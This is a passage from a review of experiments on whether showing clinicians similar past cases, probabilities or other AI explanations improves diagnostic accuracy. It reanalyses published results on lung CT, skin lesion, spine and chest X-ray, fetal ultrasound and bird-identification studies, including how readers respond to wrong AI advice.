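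| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | 14 lung CTs | 6 weeks | 35.7% | 46.4% | Median time 166 s, then 145 s; high confidence in 9 of 28 readings both times |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 4 residents, 4 senior radiologists | 108 lung CTs, different ones each time | 9 to 15 months | 44.9% | 46.7% | Mean time down 20% |
| Choe and colleagues | 8, mixed experience | 80 lung CTs | 2 weeks | 46.1% | 60.9% | – |
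| Allegretti and colleagues | 5 dermatologists | 100 skin images | – | 67.4% | 76.6% | – |
| Gassner and colleagues | 1 dermatologist, 8 residents | 100 skin images each | 1 day | 62.2% | 84.9% | Confidence 3.11, then 3.86 out of 5 |

In every row the readers worked alone first and with the system second.

Inexperienced readers often gain the most. Pogarell's students gained 55 points and the residents 33, and the students using the system scored higher than the residents' average without it. Röhrich and colleagues note that ASSERT also mainly helped less experienced physicians. In Gassner's study, the two weakest readers rose from 38% to 79% and from 44% to 84%, while the dermatologist rose from 85% to 92%. The difference is partly because someone at 85% can gain at most 15 points, and because a reader who did badly the first time through bad luck would tend to improve anyway.

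Experience may also help clinicians use similar cases. Böttcher and colleagues asked readers whether the system had helped them reach a diagnosis or raised their confidence in it. When readers had to use the system on every scan, the two residents said yes in 11 of 28 readings, and an expert radiologist said yes in 27 of 28. The researchers had expected the residents to benefit most, and they suggest that less experienced readers find the retrieved cases harder to interpret. The expert never read the scans without the system, so we don't know whether it made the expert more accurate or only more confident.

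Difficulty has less consistent effects. Haubold's residents chose from 85 diseases and had the most room to improve, but they gained only 15 points, about the same as Choe's readers, who chose from four. Clinicians have more to gain on hard cases, but those cases are often hard for the software too. Similar Patient Search also depends on the user, who must outline the right patch of lung before the search can find anything useful. One of Böttcher's residents drew more than two outlines per patient and the other about one, so the search could return different cases to each of them for the same scan.

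The clearest pattern is that gains were larger when readers had no references in the first session. The two lung studies that allowed ordinary references throughout found gains of 2 and 11 points, and the 11-point gain came from three answers. The studies by Pogarell and Haubold, which allowed no references in the first session and a textbook in the second, found gains of 15 to 55 points. A good part of these larger gains may come from giving clinicians something to read, and Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot show whether the system beats "some well-written books".

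The dermatology studies and Choe's avoid the textbook problem, and their gains of 9 to 23 points are better evidence for similar cases themselves. Even there, a reader could ignore the pictures and count the labels. If five of six neighbours say "mole", the display works much like a classifier that says "mole", and an average gain cannot reveal whether anybody compared the lesions. (A large skin cancer experiment compared similar cases with other kinds of AI support.)

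### Right answers that became wrong

Haubold and colleagues recognise that similar-looking cases of another disease could lead a resident to abandon a correct diagnosis. They conclude that this had no major impact in their study, because the average score rose by more than 80% and no resident did worse with the system. But the total score can rise even if residents abandon some correct diagnoses, as long as they correct more wrong ones.

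Haubold and colleagues did not publish the two numbers separately, but they published a kappa for the agreement between each resident's two rounds. If they calculated kappa on whether each answer was right or wrong, we can use it to calculate how many answers changed.

Resident 2, for example, got 10 scans right alone and 11 with the system. Suppose 4 of those were the same scans. Then 33 scans were wrong both times, and the two rounds agreed on 37 of 50, or 74%. Chance alone would produce agreement on 66.8%, given how rarely the resident was right. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

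(0.74 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.22

This is the published figure, and no other overlap gives it. The same method reproduces the kappas of all five residents.

| Resident | Right alone | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 46 | 18 | 56 | 84 |

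The residents lost 18 of their 46 right answers, or 39%. Resident 2's gain of one scan consists of seven corrections and six losses. (The counts in the first column come from the paper's text. One of its tables lists one fewer for three of the residents, and those counts do not fit the kappas.)

Some of the 18 losses might have happened without the system. Residents choosing among 85 diseases, often by guessing, will change some of their answers three months later even without help. Measuring how many would require a group that read the scans twice without the system. Some of the 56 corrections may also be lucky second guesses.

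Across 900 readings, Gassner and colleagues counted 224 answers that changed from wrong to right and 20 that changed from right to wrong. They take this as an important sign that the system does not lead readers into confident mistakes. In 12 of the 20, the reader's new answer matched the majority of the neighbours' labels, so the reader probably relied too much on the similar cases.

Readers lost 12 of their 560 right answers, about 2%, but relative self-reliance counts only the cases where the reader was right and the neighbours were wrong. The neighbours' majority label was wrong in about 97 of the 900 readings, and in some of those the reader was also wrong from the start. Readers therefore switched from a right answer to the neighbours' wrong one in at least 12% of the cases where they could have. If their first answers were right as often in those readings as in the rest, the rate would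 be about 20%.

The short break may have kept even this number down. After one day, a reader may remember a lesion and her diagnosis, which would make her less likely to change her answer for any reason. Haubold's gap of at least three months makes such memories unlikely but leaves more time for random changes of mind. Neither study can separate the neighbours' influence from both memory and random changes of mind.

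### What the order of reading and the choice of cases leave out

Because the unaided reading came first in all these studies, anything readers learned between sessions inflates the system's measured benefit. Several of the researchers withheld the answers, which limits this learning but doesn't rule it out. The problem remains with larger sets of images. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used 321 CT scans in *Influence of content-based image retrieval on the accuracy and inter-reader agreement*, but their three radiologists also read them first without retrieval.

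Haubold and colleagues made the most serious attempt to check whether practice, rather than the system, explained the gain in scores. A year after the session with the system, three residents read the scans again without it, and their scores did not rise significantly. This counts against a steady practice effect, though a clear fall would have been stronger evidence that the system caused the earlier gain. The residents then reread the scans with the system on the same day, and their scores rose significantly, but the second look could also have helped.

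The studies also chose patients in ways that favour retrieval. Pogarell and colleagues selected diseases that the system covered. Choe and colleagues took their 80 test patients from the case base, which Böttcher and colleagues suspect made retrieval more accurate than it would be on new patients. Both dermatology teams took test images and similar cases from the same public collection. These studies therefore do not show what clinicians do when the archive holds no case of the patient's disease.

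A shared collection can also help readers learn how common each diagnosis is. Gassner and colleagues report that moles made up almost 80% of their test images, so someone who called every lesion a mole would have beaten the readers' unaided average of 62.2%. Readers who saw rows of neighbours labelled "mole" could have learned from the labels alone how common moles were in this collection. A clinic with a different mix of patients would not get that part of the benefit, and dermatologists using an archive full of moles could become too slow to suspect cancer.

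The lung studies have the opposite imbalance, with very few healthy patients. Haubold's set included one normal scan out of 50, Röhrich's 8 out of 108 and Böttcher's 4 out of 28. Similar Patient Search has no normal cases in its archive, so every search returns diseased cases. Böttcher's residents recognised all their normal scans, and the researchers consider the risk of false alarms minor. But with so few normal scans, the studies could have missed even fairly common false alarms, which would matter much more in a hospital where most scans show no rare lung disease.

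All these studies also had few readers. Five residents reading fifty scans each make 250 readings, but these still show how only five people behave, and in Haubold's study the five residents' gains ranged from 1 scan to 13. The Pogarell, Haubold and Röhrich research teams included employees of the companies that made the systems. That doesn't make the results wrong, but hospitals would have more reason to trust a gain if independent researchers repeated it with more clinicians and with patients from elsewhere.

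## Experiments comparing similar cases with other AI support

A network that can find similar cases can usually also output a diagnosis or a probability for each disease. Studies that only compare showing similar cases with giving no support do little to help a hospital choose among these displays. The hospital needs experiments in which clinicians also see the alternatives, and researchers have run few of them.

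### One network, several displays

Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared four kinds of support for diagnosing pigmented skin lesions. They recruited 302 raters from 41 countries, of whom 169 were board-certified dermatologists, 77 were dermatology residents and 38 were general practitioners. Each rater diagnosed batches of 28 magnified photographs, with four photographs from each of seven diagnoses. The raters answered first alone and then with one kind of support, and gave 13,428 ratings in all. They saw one of the following:

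- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the network's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar cases found by comparing the network's embeddings, with the four closest archived images from each diagnosis, or 28 thumbnails in total
- the share of votes that each diagnosis had received in an earlier study with 511 human raters

| Support | Average time to answer | Effect on accuracy |
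|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 s | – |
| Network's probability for each diagnosis | 4.6 s | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Human votes for each diagnosis | 4.5 s | Net gain |
| Probability of malignancy | 5.2 s | No improvement |
| Similar cases | 16.5 s | No improvement |

The gain from the network's probabilities was well above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5 to 15.2 percentage points. Similar cases from the same network took more than three times as long to use and produced no gain. The extra 12 seconds per photograph would add about five and a half minutes over 28 photographs.

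Tschandl and colleagues also counted how many thumbnails the raters enlarged. The number was low at first and fell as raters gained experience, so the researchers concluded that people tended to ignore the similar cases over time. Raters could look at a thumbnail without enlarging it, though, and the long answer times suggest that many did. The website was designed mainly for phones and tablets, where 28 thumbnails are hard to compare.

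The researchers explain this by arguing that support should suit the task. A probability of malignancy may help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but the doctor can't use it to tell a melanoma from another skin cancer. Raters responded to the probability, switching between benign and malignant diagnoses at an average value below 25%, but they got no better at choosing among seven diagnoses. Similar cases cover all seven, but the rater has to work out the diagnosis from resemblances, which takes time and thought.

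Tschandl and colleagues add that another retrieval design might still help. They mention Cai and colleagues' refinement tools, but those did not measurably improve pathologists' accuracy.

Another feature of the display may explain more of the result. The software showed four images from every diagnosis, regardless of how the network classified the lesion. If it had shown the nearest images whatever their diagnosis, a lesion classified as melanoma would have brought up mostly melanomas, and raters could have chosen the most common label. In Tschandl's 2018 experiments, that method did about as well as the network's own scores. Raters could not use it with the 2020 display, so those who saw similar cases had to judge from the pictures without knowing the network's prediction, which the probabilities gave to other raters. The two kinds of support therefore differed in whether they included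 a prediction, as well as in format.

Even with the network's probabilities, the average rater was not more accurate than the network alone. The network got 77.7% right when each diagnosis counted equally, as it did in these batches, and raters with its help got 77.0%. This does not meet Schemmer and colleagues' stricter standard. The skin paper does report a combination that beat both the raters and the network, at 81.0%, but the researchers calculated it by averaging the network's probabilities with the votes of three to five raters.

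### Overriding the probabilities

The probabilities gave raters some guidance about when to override the network. Raters who changed their answer nearly always moved to the network's top choice. If they kept a different answer, it was usually the network's second or third choice. They were also more likely to switch when the network gave its top choice a much higher probability than theirs. The similar-case display showed no percentages, so raters could not use it to make this comparison.

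The least experienced raters changed 26.0% of their first diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for the most experienced. Experts gained 13.4% from the probabilities when they had been unsure of their first answer, but their results changed by −0.7% when they had been confident. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the support or not use it.

That rule is uncertain, partly because only 15 raters had more than ten years' experience. The researchers also inferred confidence from speed, counting an answer as confident if it was faster than that rater's average. Quick answers can be wrong, as one of the experiments on availability bias suggested.

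In a further experiment, Tschandl and colleagues gave 155 raters deliberately faulty advice. Each test had seven images with the network's real probabilities, two with falsified ones and eight from a telemedicine study. The researchers falsified the advice by taking images that the network had classified correctly and switching the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Raters' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5% with the real probabilities and fell by a median of 6.3% with the falsified ones. Raters at every level of experience were susceptible to the faulty advice.

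A network's real errors could do more harm than these random ones, because they tend to involve diseases that look alike. A random wrong diagnosis will sometimes be implausible, such as a blood-vessel growth suggested for an obvious mole. On the other hand, the raters had little reason to become suspicious, because most of the advice in each test was correct.

Tschandl and colleagues falsified only the probabilities, not the retrieved cases, so their experiment can't show whether similar cases protect clinicians from a faulty network or mislead them as well. A wrong prediction makes a list of probabilities favor the wrong diagnosis, whereas a display with four images per diagnosis includes every diagnosis whatever the network predicts. That display would mislead clinicians through wrong labels or poor examples of the correct disease. Since raters gained nothing from it, a faulty version might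 also have done little harm, but only because the display had so little influence on them.

### Similar X-rays without an answer

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) propose showing doctors similar cases without a diagnosis or a probability. They argue that systems that state either one may make doctors dependent on them and erode their skills, though they concede that this conjecture still needs strong evidence. Their remedy is "friction", a little extra work that keeps the doctor thinking. They call their display a pro-hoc explanation because the similar cases replace an answer instead of explaining one afterwards.

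Ten orthopaedic spine specialists and six orthopaedic residents tested the software by looking for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays. For each X-ray, the doctor first decided whether there was a fracture and rated the difficulty of the case and their own confidence. The software then showed three similar X-rays with their known diagnoses, and the doctor gave a final answer. This produced 288 pairs of initial and final decisions.

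Two of the three X-rays displayed always had the diagnosis that the doctor had just given, and the third had the opposite diagnosis. A doctor who wrongly saw a fracture would therefore be shown two fractures and one normal spine. This design suits a doctor who wants to test an opinion against one good counterexample, but a doctor who simply counted labels would always keep their first answer, even when it was wrong.

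Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The doctors corrected 11 of the 61 initial errors and changed 5 right answers to wrong ones. The paper gives only totals, but its published rates for each group imply the following split.

| Doctors | Decisions | Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 180 | 137 | 10 | 2 | 145 |
| 6 residents | 108 | 90 | 1 | 3 | 88 |
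| All 16 | 288 | 227 | 11 | 5 | 233 |

(One rate in the paper reads 9% where only 0.9% fits the totals.)

Cabitza and colleagues compared the two accuracy figures with a test for separate groups and got P = 0.53. Because the same doctors judged the same X-rays twice, a paired test is more suitable. A sign test looks only at the 16 changed answers and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5:

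*P* = 2 × [C(16, 11) + C(16, 12) + … + C(16, 16)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 6,885 / 65,536 ≈ 0.21

C(16, 11) is the number of ways to choose 11 answers out of 16. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence is probably even weaker than that suggests, because the test treats the 16 changes as independent, though several may have come from the same doctor or X-ray.

The results for specialists are more encouraging. Specialists corrected ten wrong answers and changed two right answers to wrong ones, which gives a P of about 0.04 by the same test. But they are one of two subgroups, the calculation again ignores clustering, and the residents' results moved slightly in the other direction.

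### The claims of benefit

Cabitza and colleagues concede that the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but they still conclude that the similar cases had a positive effect. One of their arguments is that the confidence interval for the odds ratio excludes 1. The odds ratio compares the odds of a right answer with and without support, and a value of 1 means no effect. Applying the standard formula to the counts in the table gives an odds ratio of 1.14 with an interval from 0.76 to 1.71, which includes 1.

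They also calculate the "number of decisions needed", which is how many supported decisions it takes to avoid one mistake. For all the doctors together they put it at 50, close to the simple count (a net gain of 6 in 288, or one in 48). For the specialists they put it at 6, but the simple count is a net gain of 8 in 180, or about one in 22. At a rate of one in 6, the specialists would have avoided 30 mistakes in their 180 decisions, but all 16 doctors together corrected only 11. The figure of 6 comes from a formula that converts a standardised effect size into a number of decisions, and here it evidently exaggerates the benefit.

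The doctors rated the display's usefulness at 2.7 out of 4 on average. Residents rated it higher than specialists did, although no resident became more accurate. When confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. Cabitza and colleagues regard this as a good sign, but 55 of the final answers were wrong. A doctor who becomes more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to order the scan that would reveal the mistake.

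The doctors chose well which answers to change, revising 18% of their wrong answers and only 2% of their right ones. The similar cases may not be the reason, because doctors who answer twice will reconsider the X-rays they found difficult, which are also the ones they most often get wrong. A group that took a second look without similar cases would have shown how much of the improvement came from the second look.

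The researchers discuss individual X-rays that show how resemblance could help or mislead. For two difficult fractures, the software found earlier patients with the same break at the front upper corner of a vertebra. Another patient had a fracture that is hard to see on a plain X-ray, and the most similar images in the archive came from patients without a fracture. Another had no fracture, but the closest match did. Cabitza and colleagues point out that the two mistakes have different consequences. A false alarm usually leads to another scan that corrects it, whereas a patient with a missed fracture may go untreated.

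They also suggest that, of the designs they discuss, this kind of display carries the least risk of over-reliance. Their experiment could not test this because nobody received a stated diagnosis for comparison. They acknowledge that the study was small, and estimate that confirming the overall gain in accuracy would take about 6,000 decisions, roughly 20 times as many as they collected.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) later described this finding more strongly than the original study did, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI output. They list the rise from 78.8% to 80.9% among "significant accuracy improvements" and say that the design did not induce complacency. They also conclude that explanations based on examples gave the most consistently positive results. But the strongest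 study behind that conclusion provides little evidence on whether real past cases help doctors, because its 118 participants were not experts and it used artificial images, altered so that the AI would change its prediction.

### Adding examples to a stated diagnosis

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a display that shows the AI's diagnosis for a chest X-ray alongside four other X-rays in which physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. The name refers to two checks: the AI has to retrieve correct images, and the physician has to see that they match the patient's. If the AI's diagnosis is effusion (fluid around the lung), the physician can compare the patient's X-ray with four confirmed cases.

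These four images are typical examples of the diagnosis, not cases chosen for their resemblance to the patient's X-ray, so the method is only related to similar-case support. A physician also can't count the images as votes on the diagnosis, because all four illustrate the one the AI has already given.

The participants were 69 physicians in the United States and Canada. Twenty-five were radiologists, and the others worked in internal medicine, anaesthesiology, surgery or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays, choosing from 14 options, with three X-rays in each of four conditions: no support, the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis plus a heat map they could view of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and the diagnosis with four examples. Half of the X-rays were easy and half were hard. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right about two-thirds of them.

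| Support | Physicians right when the AI was right | Physicians right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, physicians who saw its diagnosis with examples did 24 points better than physicians without support, and those who saw the diagnosis alone did 19 points better. The five-point difference is well within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 57% to 81% with examples and from 51% to 76% with the diagnosis alone.

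Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with examples, but that figure covers only the X-rays that the AI diagnosed correctly. Combining the results for X-rays the AI got right and wrong, weighted by how often each occurred, gives about 55% with examples, 52% with either the diagnosis alone or the heat map, and 38% without support.

The right-hand column, where physicians did about as well with wrong advice as with none, is harder to interpret. Solomon and colleagues take this to mean that physicians fell back on their own expertise, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe physicians as overly trusting of the AI. The accuracy figures are consistent with both accounts. The AI mostly failed on difficult X-rays, and physicians without support got only 24% of those right, so wrong advice could have changed few right answers to wrong ones. It may also have led physicians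 who would otherwise have chosen various wrong diagnoses to settle on the AI's, which wouldn't affect accuracy. The experiment also didn't record physicians' answers before they saw the advice, so the measures of relative AI reliance and self-reliance can't be calculated.

The accuracy estimates are also imprecise, because each physician saw only about one wrong diagnosis with each kind of support, which gave roughly 69 answers per kind. The confidence interval for accuracy when a wrong diagnosis came with examples runs from 12% to 43%.

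### Results by confidence and specialty

When physicians had low confidence in their answers, about 30% of those answers were right with the four examples, compared with about 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the heat map. Solomon and colleagues conclude that examples help clinicians who doubt themselves.

But the physicians rated their confidence after seeing the support, so the low-confidence answers in each condition may come from different physicians and different X-rays. If the examples made some physicians less sure of correct answers, those answers would move into the low-confidence group and raise its accuracy, even though no physician had answered more accurately. Asking for confidence before showing the support could have avoided this problem. Even at 30% accuracy, physicians with low confidence were wrong more than twice as often as they were right.

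Physicians' overall confidence barely changed with the kind of support or with whether the AI was right. Those who saw examples felt almost equally sure when the AI was right and when it was wrong, although their accuracy was 69% in one situation and 27% in the other. Their confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to when to override the AI.

When the AI was right, radiologists scored about 65% with examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the heat map. With the heat map, non-radiologists scored 20 percentage points higher than radiologists, despite having less training in reading such images. Solomon and colleagues describe radiologists as less reliant on AI, which might explain the gap if some of them rejected correct diagnoses. With only 25 radiologists answering three questions per condition, chance could also produce differences of this size.

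### What could reconcile the results

Being given an answer seems to account for most of the improvement. In the skin experiment, accuracy rose when raters saw a probability for each diagnosis, but not when they saw an equal number of images from each. The orthopaedic doctors were not given an answer, and most of the labels they saw matched their own opinion, so they seldom changed their minds. In the chest X-ray experiment, a correct diagnosis helped the physicians a great deal, and the examples helped at most a little more.

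This would also explain the gains in the dermatology reader studies by Gassner, Allegretti and their colleagues. Their displays stated no diagnosis, but readers could usually infer one from the labels on the nearest images. In the 2020 skin experiment, every diagnosis had four images, so readers could not infer a diagnosis from the labels.

In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), four pathologists looked for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes in 25 slides and graded liver cancers in 25 others. Their mean accuracy rose from 51% alone to 81% after they saw the five most similar slides for each case. Similar slides can point towards one answer, and there were only four possible liver grades. The unaided session came first, and the study didn't compare the slides with a stated diagnosis, so we can't tell how much of the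 gain came from the images and how much from the answer they implied.

Other recent experiments also suggest that explanations add little once clinicians have the AI's prediction, although the explanations were not similar cases. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), six ophthalmologists screened for diabetic eye disease more accurately with the AI's prediction, and explanations had only a small additional effect. Ud Din and colleagues found that the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a prediction, and to 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The five-point difference that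 Solomon's team found would be large by comparison, which is another reason to want a larger trial before relying on it.

The quality of the neighbours could also be part of the explanation. The skin experiment took its neighbours from an ordinary classifier, and in Liu and colleagues' neutral display, laypeople did much better with neighbours from a network trained on human judgements. Better neighbours might therefore have improved results with the retrieval display. A smaller display might have helped too, since three X-rays on a screen take much less searching than 28 thumbnails on a phone.

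Probabilities may help less experienced readers more, while similar cases may help experts more. The least experienced raters gained most from probabilities, which anyone can follow. In the orthopaedic study, the specialists gained from similar cases but the residents did not, perhaps because judging whether two spines show the same injury takes skill. The expert in Böttcher's study also found retrieved cases helpful far more often than the two residents did. However, these groups are small, and the readers who gained most in the earlier skin and lung studies were often inexperienced. Those earlier results conflict less with this pattern if the readers were mainly following the labels.

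If so, similar cases would help most when their labels agree, and would do the most harm when they agree on the wrong disease. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the pictures, researchers could show one group of clinicians the five most similar images with their labels and tell another group only that four of the five were melanomas. Ud Din and colleagues found that studies rarely make even the simpler comparison between different types of explanation for the same clinical task.

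## Experiments on whether users notice a wrong suggestion

Similar cases can expose a wrong suggestion if the clinician sees that they don't match her patient. Suppose the software suggests melanoma for a harmless mole and shows three past melanomas. If all three have ragged borders and the patient's lesion has a smooth one, she has a reason to override. But a network that misclassifies the mole as melanoma will probably also retrieve melanomas, and the nearest of those may be the most mole-like ones in the archive. If so, all three will resemble her patient's lesion and seem to support the wrong suggestion.

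Average accuracy can't show which of these happens more often, so researchers have to include wrong suggestions and count the answers to them separately. Few have done this with both clinicians and example images.

### Right and wrong advice on chest X-rays

A 2022 experiment in the United States tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were residents. The researchers invented an AI assistant, ChestAId, and told the physicians that it performed about as well as experts. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays. After reading a short history and opening the X-ray, the physician saw ChestAId's diagnosis and could accept, edit or reject it. The advice was right for six of the eight patients and wrong for the other two, who were chosen at random.

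Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. Others saw an example X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. Three radiologists prepared the boxes and examples by hand, so the experiment tested how physicians use an example but did not test how well software finds one. As in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, the example always illustrated the stated diagnosis.

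| ChestAId's advice | Physicians right, with boxes | Physicians right, with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

After wrong advice, physicians ended with a wrong diagnosis about three times in four, whichever explanation came with it. Those shown examples were wrong 2.5 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. A simple calculation from the counts gives a range for the true difference from about 6 points against examples to 11 points in their favour. Showing one example may therefore help modestly, but it did not enable most physicians to catch the errors.

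When the advice was right, physicians with examples did 7.5 points worse than those with boxes, a significant difference. They also spent longer on the advice, about 23 seconds compared with 19. The researchers measured what they call "simple trust", which is high when a physician quickly moves to agree with the advice. It was higher with boxes than with examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. Examples apparently made physicians more hesitant in general, without making them detectably better at rejecting wrong advice.

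One reason may be that any two patients' X-rays differ in many harmless ways, which could raise doubts about a right diagnosis as easily as a wrong one. Boxes also show physicians where to look, whereas the fracture in another patient's X-ray may be somewhere else. When ChestAId correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with boxes got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those with an example.

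The effect of wrong advice varied widely between patients. Among physicians shown an example, 14 of 24 still gave the right diagnosis when ChestAId mistook pneumonia for congested blood vessels in the lungs, but only 2 of 31 did when it mistook the rib fracture for a lung nodule. These groups are small, but the difference suggests that the particular mistake may matter more than the form of explanation.

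Some physicians did sense that something was wrong. Radiologists rated wrong advice about 1.2 points less useful than right advice on a scale from −4 to 4, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points less useful. Physicians were also slightly less confident in their final diagnosis after wrong advice, but they did not spend significantly longer considering wrong advice than right advice.

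These figures don't give an override rate. A physician who rejected the wrong advice but then chose another wrong diagnosis counts as wrong, so physicians probably overrode ChestAId somewhat more often than the table suggests. Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so we don't know how often the wrong advice led physicians away from a correct diagnosis, and we can't calculate relative self-reliance.

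Other types of explanation have not solved the problem. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about heat maps, boxes, written reports and chatbots, and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses.

### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

Reliance is harder to define when a model estimates a quantity, because the estimate can be slightly wrong or badly wrong. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age, the time since a pregnancy began, from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They worked alone first, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages.

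The model stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and compared them with parts of the new image. It added up the weighted similarities to choose an age range of about two weeks. The explanation showed the matching regions, so a clinician could reason that a fetus was about 30 weeks old because part of its head looked like part of a 30-week fetus. Nicolson and colleagues simplified the model so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average.

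The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 with the explanation. The drop from 15.7 to 14.3 was not statistically significant. These errors are large because sonographers normally measure the fetus and consult a growth chart, and are not trained to judge fetal age by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days.

To classify reliance, Nicolson and colleagues compared the model's error with the clinician's first error. Let *p*₁ be the clinician's first estimate, *p*₂ the estimate after seeing the model's, *m* the model's estimate and *y* the true age. The clinician relied on the model if the second estimate was closer to it:

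|*p*₂ − *m*| < |*p*₁ − *m*|

The model deserved reliance if it was closer to the truth than the clinician had been:

|*m* − *y*| < |*p*₁ − *y*|

Relying on the model when its estimate is worse than the clinician's own first estimate is over-reliance, and failing to rely on it when its estimate is better is under-reliance. Otherwise, reliance is appropriate. Suppose a sonographer first estimates 30 weeks, the model estimates 24, and she changes her answer to 28. If the fetus is 25 weeks old, her reliance was appropriate. If it is 28 weeks old, she over-relied, even though her final answer is exactly right, because her first estimate was off by two weeks and the model's by four. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their definition measures whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved.

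By this definition, 65.8% of responses showed appropriate reliance without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that was not significant. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, which implies very roughly 20% and 10% of responses. The model was usually more accurate than the clinicians, so they had fewer chances to over-rely, and the lower rate of over-reliance does not show that they were good at resisting bad estimates. For example, if the model was worse than the clinician on a quarter of the images, over-reliance on 10% of all images would mean over-reliance on 40% of the images where the model was worse.

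### Why the same explanations helped some clinicians and hurt others

Six of the ten clinicians became more accurate when shown the explanations, and four became less accurate. The change in average error ranged from a 7.1-day decrease to a 4.6-day increase. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images without explanations to 98% with them, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This second clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

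Neither change shows that a clinician learned to spot the model's mistakes. Someone who copied every model estimate would have beaten the group's average at every stage, so people could improve simply by agreeing more often. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved (*r* = −0.74 between their rating and the change in their error). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that people knew when explanations helped, but those who liked the explanations may just have followed the model more. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, though ten people are too few to rule out such patterns.

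Trust did not rise, although the researchers had expected it to. Once explanations appeared, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1, but neither change was significant. Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly at each stage, perhaps partly because they did the task three times. By the end, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such a tool in practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3).

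Their comments suggest why. One clinician couldn't understand why some examples came from completely different stages of pregnancy, and another found that the marked regions often had nothing to do with the image being judged. Nicolson and colleagues had allowed each prototype to support several age ranges, because neighbouring ages share many features. This probably caused some of the odd matches. A mismatch is a useful warning only if it appears more often when the estimate is wrong. If the model's design produces mismatches for right and wrong estimates alike, a clinician who treats them as warnings will reject correct estimates too.

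Results with other types of explanation are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In some studies, explanations of wrong advice had the desirable effect of reducing clinicians' trust in the AI.

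### Judging predictions without knowing the subject

Clinicians bring their own knowledge to an example, so it is hard to tell how much they learn from the example itself. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) removed prior knowledge as far as possible. They asked online workers to judge whether a model had correctly identified a bird's species, giving them only the photograph and the explanation, with the species names hidden. Fifty people took part in each test.

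Two of the models used prototypes. ProtoPNet, which Nicolson and colleagues built their model on, compares regions of the photograph with ten prototypes for each species. ProtoTree checks for one prototype at a time, as in a flow chart. The other two explanations were heat maps.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
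| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| GradCAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |

With every type of explanation, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The last column shows how well they could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They had some ability to do this with ProtoPNet and almost none with ProtoTree. Results varied widely between individuals, so the small difference between ProtoPNet and BagNet means little, but being examples was evidently not enough to make prototypes useful.
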